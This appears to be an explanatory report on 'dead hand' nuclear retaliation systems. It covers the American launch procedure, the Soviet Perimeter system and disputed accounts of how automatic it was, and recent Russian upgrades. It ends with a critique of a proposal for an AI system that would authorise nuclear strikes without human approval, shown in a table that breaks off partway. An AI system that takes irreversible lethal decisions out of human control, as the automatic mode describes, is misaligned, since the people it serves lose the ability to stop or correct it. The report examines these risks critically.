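# The "Dead Hand" automated nuclear launch concept and why the United States says it will not adopt one

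## What a dead hand is, and how an American nuclear launch is ordered today

A dead hand is a system that orders nuclear retaliation, or makes it possible, under conditions a government has set in advance in case its leaders can no longer give the order. The Soviet Union built a partly automated one, called Perimeter, in which officers in a bunker would by most accounts have taken the last step. A few American strategists have argued that the United States needs its own version, using artificial intelligence. American officials say that a human will always decide on nuclear use, though they are automating other tasks around that decision. The popular image comes from Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film *Dr. Strangelove*. As the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019) recounts, the film's doomsday machine would trigger itself after a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, but it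 fails to deter one because the Soviets have kept it secret.

Nuclear deterrence depends on a believable second strike, which means retaliation with the forces that survive an attack. The United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines that an enemy would struggle to find, so some weapons would probably survive almost anything. The ability to order their use is more vulnerable. An attacker could hope to escape retaliation through a decapitation strike, which aims to kill or isolate the leaders who could order a response. Winnefeld is a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning organisation. In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (2019), he warned that if the president died before acting, it would be very difficult to get a usable decision from a successor.

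Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, sensors, links and procedures through which a country orders its nuclear weapons into use or holds them back. The American version consists of perhaps 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) says it must provide both positive control, which means that the weapons always work when the president orders their use, and negative control, which means that they never work otherwise. A dead hand would loosen negative control to protect positive control in the one case where the president is dead or out of reach.

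### The steps of a launch

A launch in response to an attack has six steps, and machines could take over some far more easily than others.

1. Detect the incoming missiles. Satellites and radars do this already.
2. Assess whether the signals mean an attack, how large it is and where it is heading. Computers predict the impact points, and human warning teams state how confident they are. A machine could do the whole job, well or badly.
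3. Decide whether to retaliate, and against what.
4. Authorise the response, which means proving that the order comes from someone entitled to give it. In practice people compare codes, and software can do that too.
5. Transmit the order to the forces. Radio and satellite links carry it, but people at a command post still prepare and send it.
6. Fire. Crews turn keys, and engineers could build a circuit that closes without them.

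Deciding differs from the other steps because no sensor reading can settle whether a country should retaliate, how heavily, or whether it should wait an hour. An engineer can automate the decision only by fixing the answer beforehand, in the form "if these conditions hold, launch". Whether a launch happens then depends entirely on the assessment, so any false reading that meets the conditions produces one.

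### Automatic systems, delegation, relays and advice

People use the phrase "dead hand" loosely, and arguments about it often run together systems that automate quite different steps.

In a fully automatic system, machines carry out all six. Once people have built it and switched it on, it can launch missiles without further human action. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger*, published in early 2020, concluded from the available reporting that neither the United States nor Russia had one.

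A delegating system passes the launch decision to surviving officers, so a human still makes it, but not the one who normally would. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes Perimeter as a system of this kind, which would monitor for a nuclear attack and, if it could not connect to the Soviet leadership, give launch authority to the lower-ranking official who operated it.

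A government can delegate launch authority without a computer. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) recounts that from 1957 to 1968 the United States had standing orders, code-named Furtherance, for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. The orders were a form of predelegation, which means granting subordinates authority in advance for stated circumstances. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with President Lyndon Johnson recommended changing the orders, and he did. Later governments cut predelegation back further. The last formal grant, which let the commander of NORAD use low-yield weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, seems to have ended in 1992. The Pentagon did not finish fitting the coded locks that took away submarine crews' technical ability to launch on their own until 1997.

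Knight-Boyle concludes that no predelegated authority remains. But Hays writes that if the command centres on the ground fail, a general or admiral aboard an airborne command post may direct nuclear operations under classified rules on how national authority passes down. Those rules may cover only carrying out an order that a president or lawful successor has already given, but outsiders can't tell.

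A relay only carries an order. From 1963 until the early 1990s, the US Air Force kept rockets with a radio transmitter in place of a warhead. If other links had failed, the rockets would have flown over the missile fields broadcasting the launch code, but somebody still had to decide to use them. A present-day arrangement is also confused with a dead hand. American missile crews must respond to a prompt on their consoles every six hours, and if they miss it for ten minutes, the missiles begin monitoring for a launch command from an aircraft. As The War Zone explains, the missiles stay in their silos unless they receive a valid code from outside, and a missed prompt does not cause anyone to send one.

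The last type of AI only informs human decisions. It might sort sensor data, flag a probable launch or compare response options, and a human would then decide. Hays thinks that it could make warnings clearer and so leave more time for discussion. It could also mislead people, who are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) warns that operators may lack the time or information to challenge a wrong answer. The value of leaving the decision to a human therefore depends on what that person can check.

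Winnefeld wants the president to have the option of ordering a response that starts only after a few hours. The president could cancel it if the warning proved false, but it would go ahead if the attack was real and killed the president. He stresses that this is not an automatic system, and he is right that a human would have made the decision. But as with a dead hand, retaliation would follow the president's death without anyone making a new decision.

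### The American procedure

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Knight-Boyle reports that the National Security Council first put this authority into written policy in 1948. The usual legal basis for it is the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. The president may consult advisers but does not need their agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's brief on launch authority. Officers have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but according to the same brief, doubts about its legality would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to outright refusal.

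Cold War planners designed the procedure for a massive surprise attack, so that the president could "launch under attack", meaning fire after warning of incoming missiles but before they land. A land-based missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to the coast might take about 15. Warning the president and then sending and carrying out the order would take up part of that time. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide.

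Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, set out how those minutes might pass after a Russian launch:

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the heat of the missiles' engines |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
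| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and computers update the predicted targets |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives the order and proves their identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check it, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
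| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |

The American system relies on two independent kinds of sensor, a principle called "dual phenomenology". Infrared satellites detect the launch, and radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts later detect the missiles in mid-flight. A fault that causes a false reading in one kind of sensor should not affect the other. But in Blair's timeline, the radar data arrive while the president is already deliberating, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president under this pressure might order a launch before they arrive. The timeline also describes the slower of the two attacks. A missile from a nearby submarine could already have landed by minute 18, when the order goes out.

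When a warning looks serious, officers first connect the president, the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and others in an emergency conference. If the president wants to discuss strike options, the officer running the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room, then opens a formal decision conference. Advisers do not always join in time, according to Blair, and those who do only listen unless the president asks for their views.

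A military aide follows the president everywhere with the "football", a briefcase that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. To order a launch, the president chooses an option and reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The war room then turns the choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. The message contains the war plan, the launch time and the codes the crews need.

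Crews check the message against codes they keep in locked safes. A submarine launch reportedly requires four people to cooperate. On land, five two-officer crews together control a squadron of 50 missiles, and the missiles launch if any two crews turn their keys. The six officers in the other three crews could all refuse without stopping the launch. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after it has launched.

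All of these people are humans in the loop, in the sense that the process cannot continue until someone acts. But only the president decides whether to retaliate. The crews check that a message is genuine, and a machine with the right codes could send one that passed their check. An American dead hand could therefore take over the president's role and leave every officer who turns a key in place.

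An attack that destroyed the fixed command centres would not by itself stop a launch order from getting through. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can serve as a flying command post for the president and the defence secretary. Another aircraft, the E-6B, can pass orders to submarines and bombers and can launch the land-based missiles directly. Even with these aircraft, someone with the authority to give an order has to be alive and in contact. The procedure also does not require a president to fire on warning. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy lets the president "ride out" an attack and strike back with the forces that remain after absorbing the explosions. Waiting gives more time to be certain, but it also makes it more important that someone who can give the order survives.

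### Fixed rules and machine learning

A machine that took over any of these steps could work in one of two ways. In a rule-based system, engineers write out the conditions and the response. One rule might pass launch authority to the duty officer if sensors register nuclear explosions on national territory and no signal has come from the high command for a set time. Schwartz and Horowitz put Perimeter in this class. An inspector can read such rules and work out afterwards which of them produced a given result. The rules are also rigid, because the system applies them even in situations the engineers never imagined.

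In machine learning, developers give a program many examples instead of writing the rule themselves, and training adjusts the program's internal settings until its outputs match the examples well enough. The program can pick up patterns too subtle for anyone to write down. Chatham House objects that such models do not recognise patterns as humans do, so people find it hard to understand how a model reached a decision and cannot always reproduce it. Training also requires good data, and Dumbacher calls producing such data for an early-warning model a notable challenge.

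A dead hand does not need machine learning, as the Soviet example shows, but the current American debate covers both machine learning and fixed rules, and a designer could combine them. A trained model might estimate how likely it is that the sensor data show an attack, and a one-line rule might send the launch order whenever the model's confidence passed a threshold. Anyone could audit the rule in a minute but would learn very little from it about when the system would fire, because that would depend on the model.

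## Perimeter: the Soviet system and what is known about it

Soviet planners began work on Perimeter in the 1970s because they feared an American decapitation strike. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, writes in the book chapter *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* that the Soviet Union had centralised the launch decision so heavily that an enemy who destroyed the central command post and killed the top leaders might have prevented any retaliation. According to Missilery.info, a reference site on Soviet missiles, the government ordered the Yuzhnoye design bureau on 30 August 1974 to develop a missile that would carry a powerful radio transmitter and broadcast launch orders across the country.

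Many accounts trace the system to the Pershing II, an accurate missile that the United States began basing in West Germany in December 1983. Soviet planners then expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion, according to an article by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, reprinted in part in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) interviewed former Soviet officials about this period for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon. One of the officials, Vitaly Katayev of the Communist Party's Central Committee, said the Pershings could only have been aimed at the leadership in Moscow, because most Soviet missiles were out of range. His department treated the early 1980s as a pre-war period and kept someone on duty every night.

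But the Perimeter project was already nine years old when the Pershings arrived, so their deployment could have made it urgent but could not have been the reason it began. The older fear was of an American first strike in general. General Varfolomei Korobushin had been responsible for control systems in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which runs Russia's land-based missiles. He told the same interviewers that from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first.

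Some Soviet leaders also dreaded the decision itself. During a command exercise in 1972, officers asked Leonid Brezhnev to push a button that would launch missiles. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), a general who was present recalled that Brezhnev "trembled" and asked the defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who helped build Perimeter, saw relief from this burden as one of the system's merits. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Thompson.

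### The 1984 test

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched 40 minutes apart in what looked like a routine test. Blair (1993) later reconstructed the event in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, and American officials confirmed key details to him.

The exercise began in a mock war room in Leningrad, where the General Staff, the highest military body, sent a message that activated a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station passed a launch order to an SS-20 missile at the Kapustin Yar test site. The missile, which carried radio equipment, flew within range of SS-18 silos in Kazakhstan and relayed the order to them. One SS-18 taking part in the exercise then launched and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

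The two flights are good evidence that a rocket in the air could launch another missile on the ground, but they don't show who or what had launched the first rocket, which witnesses later disagreed about. Perimeter went into service in 1985, according to *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay by Beudot that relies heavily on the journalist David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*.

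### How Perimeter would order a launch

The best-known description of Perimeter's logic comes from Yarynich, who explained it at length to Thompson. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) summarises most of that description, and other accounts cover the last steps.

1. A high official switches the system on during a crisis. Until then it stays mostly dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
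3. If the sensors register one, the system tries to contact the political and military leaders through the General Staff. If somebody there is alive and in touch, the decision stays with them.
4. If the lines are dead, launch authority passes to the officers on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing every rank in between.
5. The officers decide whether to launch the command rockets, which broadcast the order to the rest of the force.

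Hoffman gives much the same sequence in a passage quoted by Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon*. He calls switching the system on the "permission sanction" and places three duty officers in hardened concrete globes deep underground. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost if You Keep* (2009), summarising Thompson, describes a single man with a launch button.

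The bunker crew would receive authority to launch only if three conditions held at once: the government had given permission in advance, nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory, and the leadership could not be reached. An ordinary communications failure would not be enough, nor would an explosion if the General Staff still answered. But a government would deliberately meet the first condition in a crisis, and the crew's authority to launch would then depend only on the sensors and the state of the telephone lines.

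The sources disagree about who can give the advance permission. Podvig writes in his book that it must come from the supreme commander, the country's political leader. He thinks the permission would probably be sent with the "preliminary command", an order that connects all the links of the command system so that they can carry a launch order. In Blair's account, the General Staff activates the system by transmitting part of the unlock codes, which it holds. If Blair is right, Soviet generals could have switched on Perimeter without a civilian's approval.

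A preliminary command can also go out by mistake. *Is the Dead Hand back?* (Podvig, 2026) repeats a story from Yarynich's book in which the Rocket Forces command centre did this. Only one missile division followed the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognised the mistake.

### The command rockets

Perimeter used command rockets to deliver a launch order because an attack that killed the leaders would probably also have cut the cables and destroyed the radio stations. According to Blair, the bunker's equipment would form the order and send it through a buried low-frequency antenna to rocket sites as far as 600 miles away. The rockets stood in silos built for the SS-17 missile or on mobile launchers. Korobushin said the silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, more than twice the minimum he gave for ordinary Soviet missile silos.

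A command rocket would fly over the missile fields, continuously transmitting the launch order and authorisation codes. The broadcast would last 20 to 50 minutes according to Podvig's book, and about 30 according to Blair. Missiles in silos could receive the signal and launch without their crews doing anything. Podvig adds that later versions could also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

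The idea resembled the American rocket relay, but bypassing the crews particularly appealed to Soviet commanders. Beudot, citing Hoffman, reports that many officers in exercises responded to a launch order by trying to call headquarters to verify it. This is a sensible precaution in peacetime, but after a decapitation strike nobody at headquarters would have answered. By letting the rockets launch the missiles directly, the designers removed both the delay and the chance for hundreds of officers to question the order.

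### How automatic was it?

Everyone who has described Perimeter agrees that surviving missiles could launch without a crew. They disagree about whether people in a bunker had to launch the command rockets or the sensors could do it. Perimeter delegated the decision to retaliate in the first case and automated it in the second. Writers have often treated evidence for crewless missiles as evidence for an automatic decision, and Podvig criticized a later article by Blair for this.

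The strongest claim for full automation comes from Korobushin. In December 1992 he told Hines and colleagues that Russia had a system that would launch all its remaining missiles even if an attack destroyed every command centre and killed every leader. He said a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command rockets without anyone pushing a button. When Hines asked whether an earthquake might set it off, Korobushin said the system was off and Russia would turn it on only in a crisis. He did not explain how well it could distinguish a false signal from a real one once it was on.

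Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than 30 years working on missiles and their control systems, contradicted him. Surikov told Hines and colleagues that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger, and that his institute's director and the Central Committee secretary in charge of military industry had approved it. But he said that Korobushin, as an adviser, had persuaded Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, to reject it, and that the trigger "was never realized".

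Surikov and Korobushin cannot both be right about what the Soviet Union deployed. Surikov had little to gain by saying that the marshal had rejected his invention. Korobushin had a reason to make the automatic system sound as formidable as possible, because he brought it up while arguing that an American plan to target Soviet leaders would have been futile. No transcript of either interview survives, and the interviewers wrote up both from notes.

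A 1985 memo by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, supports Surikov. Podvig published an extract in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces. In it, Belyakov complained that officials had paid too little attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system, which the top command would activate in a crisis. He would hardly have written this if such a system had already been on duty. The complaint also fits Surikov's account that Belyakov's part of the party apparatus backed the design before the military refused it. The memo deserves more weight than any of the later recollections because Belyakov was writing for colleagues at the time, not for foreign visitors years afterwards.

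According to Podvig's book, Soviet planners gave up the original plan for Perimeter because they worried that they might be unable to stop the process once it had begun. Under that plan, a leader could activate the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch by themselves unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. This let the leader cancel the launch if the warning was false and ensured retaliation if the leader died. Hoffman similarly writes in *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race* that Soviet officials designed a fully automatic system, reconsidered, and built a semi-automatic one that left the decision to three duty officers.

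Blair's position was closer to this than his reputation suggests. In his 1993 article, he wrote that the system could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead, and readers remembered that claim. But he also wrote there that a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", with everything else automated. He later called the system "semi-automatic". He never settled whether the team had any real choice or merely worked the equipment.

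Podvig's view has also changed. In 2006 he wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In 2026 he wrote that the system's logic makes automatic operation possible in principle, and that the capability existed in the 1980s, although the Soviet Union did not operate the system that way. Most likely, Soviet engineers designed an automatic trigger and may have built some of what it required, but the military chose to keep people at the last step.

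This conclusion rests on very few witnesses. In a note to his book, Podvig warns that almost no information exists about the Russian command system and names Blair, Yarynich and one magazine article as his main sources. Blair did not name the Russians he had interviewed. Thompson relied largely on Yarynich. The Wilson Center's *Book Discussion* notes that Hoffman drew much of his book from Katayev's papers. Katayev had also lent his office for the Korobushin interview and taken part in it. So when several books agree about the sensors or the bunker, they may be repeating the same two or three people. Few others have been willing to talk. According to ABC News, Yarynich worried about his safety because a Russian official who had discussed the system with Americans died after falling down a flight of stairs.

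### What the officers in the bunker could add

Yarynich regarded the bunker crew as a "last layer of sanity", a phrase Beudot takes from Hoffman. He thought the officers might refuse to launch even during a real attack, since there would be little point in destroying the other half of the world. But when Thompson (2009) asked what he would do himself, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button." Hoffman expected a well-drilled crew to push it if the short checklist was complete.

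Podvig doubts that it matters much whether a person or a circuit acts at this point. If the crew's job is to turn a key when a red light comes on, he argues, engineers could wire the light to the key and get the same result. He worries more about the earlier stage, when people and machines assess the warning data and someone issues the preliminary command.

He is right about an officer who only follows the checklist. But the divisions that received the mistaken preliminary command also had an order and a procedure to follow, and most of them caught the error and ignored the command. Those divisions had other sources of information and a headquarters to ask, whereas the Perimeter crew would receive authority to launch only after losing contact with everyone who might tell them that the sensors were wrong. Unlike a circuit, the crew could refuse on moral grounds or because the situation made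 no sense to them, but they could do little to check whether an attack had really happened.

### Whether it calmed Soviet leaders

Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told Thompson that Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain the Soviet side. A leader who sees an unclear warning on radar and expects to be dead in 10 minutes has a strong reason to fire at once. With Perimeter available, the leader could switch it on and wait. If the warning turned out to be a false alarm, such as a flock of geese, Perimeter would stand down. If the attack was real, somebody would retaliate whether or not the leader survived. Zheleznyakov said the system was meant to cool down "hotheads and extremists" who might otherwise demand an early launch.

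A nuclear explosion on one's own territory is much easier to confirm than a missile launch thousands of miles away, which is difficult to identify, as the Soviet false alarm of 1983 showed. A system that waits for explosions therefore needs less guesswork than one that fires on warning.

Surikov's testimony gives this argument some support, although he was talking about something else. He said that well-informed Soviet leaders preferred to strike first in a crisis because they did not believe their forces and communications would work after an attack. If that was their reason, a reliable way to order retaliation would have weakened the temptation to strike first.

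The Soviet Union also kept preparing to launch under attack. Korobushin said his main objective had been a system that could fire as soon as it detected an attack. Radar could confirm the incoming missiles about 14 minutes before the first impact, and an order from Moscow took 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Podvig disagrees with him about doctrine and holds that the main Soviet plan since the early 1970s had been to absorb an attack before retaliating. On either view, Perimeter made waiting less dangerous for deterrence, but a frightened leader in the mid-1980s could still have fired on warning. There is no public record of a Soviet leader switching it on in a crisis or holding back because it existed. The claim that it had a calming effect comes from people who worked on Soviet weapons and were explaining them about 25 years later.

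The restraint might also have carried a risk. A leader who switched Perimeter on would have handed launch authority, under certain conditions, to a few officers underground at the most dangerous moment of a crisis. That may still have been safer than launching on a doubtful radar signal, but it was not safer than leaving the system off and waiting.

### The objection that a secret system cannot deter

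When the story of Perimeter came out, the Soviet Union seemed to have made the mistake from *Dr. Strangelove* in real life. Yuli Kvitsinsky, who led Soviet arms negotiations at the time, told Thompson that nobody had ever informed him about Perimeter. When Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, Woolsey said he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that".

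The objection is largely correct about Perimeter's effect on the United States in the 1980s. The system could not have deterred an American president from trying to kill the Soviet leadership if no one had told him it existed. American intelligence had seen the 1984 test, but it had looked unremarkable. Belyakov evidently saw the problem, since his memo called for an automatic system "with a notification to the adversary".

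*The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (The Dish, 2009) quotes Thompson's three explanations for the silence. Soviet officials kept everything secret out of habit. They also feared that the Americans would find a way to disable the system if they knew of it. And if the purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders, only those leaders had to know. The last explanation answers the objection, but accepting it means giving up the claim that Perimeter deterred an American attack while it was secret. After Blair described the system in the *New York Times* in October 1993, an attacker had reason to take it into account.

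### Perimeter today

Russian officials have since spoken about Perimeter in public, usually without details. General Sergei Karakayev, the head of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed its existence in 2011. Another Russian general, Viktor Yesin, later said that the system was functioning and had been improved, though Warrior Maven notes that he did not explain what either word meant. In November 2020 Vladimir Putin told officials to keep upgrading the nuclear command systems "no matter how modern and advanced" they were, as The Moscow Times (2020) reported.

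Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, used the system as a threat in the summer of 2025. During a public quarrel with Donald Trump, he reminded him on Telegram how dangerous the legendary "Dead Hand" could be. Trump responded by ordering two nuclear submarines to "appropriate" areas, according to Il Giornale's *Putin rispolvera la "Mano Morta"*. The threat did not make the American side more cautious, at least in public. Medvedev gave no new information about Perimeter. The system had been secret in the 1980s, but by 2025 it was famous enough that he could make the threat just by naming it.

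In September 2026 three news organisations reported that Russia had greatly expanded Object 1335, a command bunker connected with Perimeter. The bunker lies inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Between 2018 and 2024 the military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers for the site, according to Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026), which drew on more than two million Russian procurement documents. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) reports that the documents mention at least 24 underground chambers and that the main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart.

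Danwatch and its partner, the *Sunday Times*, presented this as the revival of a dormant system. Podvig disagrees and says nobody ever deactivated Perimeter. He cites a chronology of the military unit at the site, printed on a poster found by the Dossier Center, the third partner in the investigation. Construction began in 1982, and Podvig thinks the chronology leaves no doubt that the facility was operating before the recent work. He also stresses that Object 1335 is only one of many reserve command posts, and that Perimeter is only one of many ways to send a launch order.

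Publications by Russian officers show that something new went into service. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who had worked on the original Perimeter, led a modernisation after 2005. LB.ua (2026) reports that the upgrade added mobile command posts and satellite links. Khalin wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put Perimeter's automation system at Object 1335 on experimental duty, and a Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023. These accounts don't contradict Podvig, because engineers could have installed a new control system in a bunker that had never closed.

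Khalin claims that the modernised system can work in either an "automated" or an "automatic" mode. In automated mode, machines do much of the work but an operator has to confirm the launch. TSN's *"Мертвая рука" Путина* explains that in automatic mode, the procedure can run to the end without a further command once the leadership has activated it. Podvig replies that this capability is old. Even if Podvig is right, Khalin's statement matters because he worked on both versions and says the equipment can now do what Akhromeyev reportedly refused to deploy. But Khalin is one retired general describing his own project, and no public evidence shows that Russia has ever used the automatic mode, or under what circumstances it would.

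Experts disagree about why Russia spent so much on the bunker. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks Russia is worried about growing American capabilities. Tom Røseth of Norway's military academy connects the work with new threats to buried targets, such as the bunker-busting bombs that the United States used in Iran. The Russian government's newspaper printed both explanations in Esina (2026), *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара "Периметр"*. Podvig sees no sign of paranoia and considers a command post that can survive an attack a normal part of any nuclear force. Some experts cited by iDNES.cz's *Objekt 1335. Rusové obnovili bunkr soudného dne* believe the defence ministry published its orders for building materials so that the West would notice. That would fit Medvedev's post, but Danwatch reports that the Russian authorities repeatedly tried to restrict access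 to the database from which its reporters took the documents.

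## The case for an American dead hand

The best-known argument for an American dead hand comes from Adam Lowther, a political scientist and Navy veteran who taught deterrence and NC3 courses for the Air Force, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired Air Force colonel who spent 17 years in nuclear work. *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, August 2019) argued that the United States might have to build "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". The two men cited Perimeter as a precedent and expected comparisons with *Dr. Strangelove*. Both taught at institutions with military ties, but they said they were speaking for themselves, not the government.

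### The argument of 2019

The argument starts with shrinking flight times. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and missiles later cut this to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin expect new weapons to cut it again. They quote a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles can hide their target until the last few seconds by manoeuvring on the way down. Stealthy cruise missiles, which fly low and by roundabout routes, already exist, and a Russian firm markets a launcher that looks like a shipping container. An attacker could use such missiles to knock out parts of the NC3 system before the main strike.

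The two authors use the term "attack-time compression" for this shrinking of the time between an attack's detection and its arrival. They fear it will leave a president unable to detect an attack, decide on a response and direct the forces before the system breaks down. In *Whither Skynet?*, the weapons analyst O'Brien (2019) denies that the new Russian weapons have changed the balance much.

Lowther and McGiffin consider three remedies before they come to AI, and find a serious cost in each.

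- **A sturdier second strike.** The United States could put its land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in silos, absorb an attack and then decide. This would mean redesigning a modernisation programme that was already expected to cost $494 billion over ten years. It would also mean accepting many American deaths, and perhaps the loss of the country's leaders, before any response.
- **Pre-emption.** Better intelligence could show that an enemy was preparing to attack, and the president could strike first. The authors call this "antithetical to American values", though they think it might be better than the destruction of American society.
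- **Equal pressure on rivals.** The United States could place nuclear missiles near its rivals' borders and coasts, so that they too had only minutes to react. The authors hope that shared danger would push everyone towards arms control, as they believe it did before the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But if one power refused to negotiate, the result would be a race for the ability to strike first.

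The fourth option is AI. At first the authors propose using it only to help people detect an attack and find the planned response that best fits it. They concede that this would ease the time pressure only "to a small degree", because a president who had six minutes would still have to decide in that time. They therefore propose that the president decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI would then detect the attack, select one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

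They were less attached to this plan than their title suggested. Near the end of the article they wrote that the choice between AI, the other remedies and some different path was "not our primary concern". They mainly wanted to persuade readers that replacing old equipment with newer versions would not solve the problem of time. After two months of mostly hostile responses, Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, said they had picked a provocative title to attract attention to a neglected subject. He complained that critics demanded perfection from AI while forgiving human errors caused by stress, bias and group-think. He argued that the United States had avoided nuclear mistakes through layers of safeguards, and that any AI would need them too. He expected no system to be chosen until several technologies had matured.

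### The design of 2024

Five years later the pair had dropped the other three remedies. *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks in 2024, cited China's nuclear build-up, Russia's threats during its war in Ukraine and North Korea's growing arsenal. It also gave much more weight than before to presidents' lack of practice. The military regularly rehearses a nuclear attack, but the president does not take part, and so would face the hardest decision in the job for the first time during a real attack.

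Under their plan, a newly elected president would meet with advisers in peacetime, review a wide range of possible first strikes and choose a response to each. Technicians would enter the choices into the system. This structure comes from a model that the Naval Postgraduate School developed for autonomous ships, in which AI interprets the sensor data but the top-level decisions come from a list people prepared beforehand. The authors say they oppose using a general AI that could reason about anything.

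The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster than the present system and show the president the prepared response that most closely matched the attack under way, leaving the president to decide. In automatic mode, it would select the closest match and authorise it without human approval. A president who feared an attack could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary, hoping to encourage restraint. The announcement would avoid the secrecy that kept the film's doomsday machine from deterring an attack.

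Several algorithms of different designs would perform each task that the system gave to AI, such as judging whether a heat signature came from a long-range missile. The result would move forward only if all of them agreed; otherwise, a human would have to step in. The proposal likens the algorithms to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes are unlikely to line up. The analogy holds only if algorithms of different designs tend to make different mistakes.

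Even if they did, requiring unanimity would mean referring some real attacks to a human. If three algorithms each recognised a real attack 95 times in 100, and their failures were unrelated, all three would agree in about 86 cases out of 100. The other 14 would go to a human. Lowther and McGiffin do not explain who this person would be, how long the system would wait for an answer, or what it would do if the attack had already killed everyone qualified to give one. A dead hand exists for that last case, so this is the most important gap in the design.

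### One attack in both modes

An example shows how the modes differ. Suppose that soon after the election, the president considers a hypothetical attack in which a submarine off the Atlantic coast fires twelve missiles at Washington and several command posts, and chooses to respond by striking the attacker's missile silos and air bases but sparing its cities. Two years later, during a crisis, satellites detect eight launches from the same waters. Ten minutes earlier, the other country's leader had telephoned to say that the crew of one of its submarines had mutinied.

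In manual mode, the algorithms all classify the launches as real, and officers connect the president with advisers. The screen shows the response prepared for the twelve-missile attack, which is the closest match on the list. The president can order it, choose something else or wait. The caller might be lying, but the president can take the call into account and ask whether a mutiny justifies destroying another country's nuclear forces.

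In automatic mode, the system makes the same match and authorises the strike. The call has no effect unless the planners anticipated a mutiny and gave the system a way to recognise one. The president may be alive, in contact and unwilling to retaliate, but the proposal describes no way to stop a response once the system has authorised it.

Perimeter, as most witnesses describe it, would have handled the same attack differently:

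| Step | American manual mode | American automatic mode | Perimeter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on | Works all the time | President switches modes in a crisis | High official activates it in a crisis |
| Detection | Sensors detect incoming weapons | Same | Sensors detect nuclear explosions on home soil |
| Assessment | Algorithms must agree, or a human steps in | Same | Fixed rules, plus a check for contact with the leadership |
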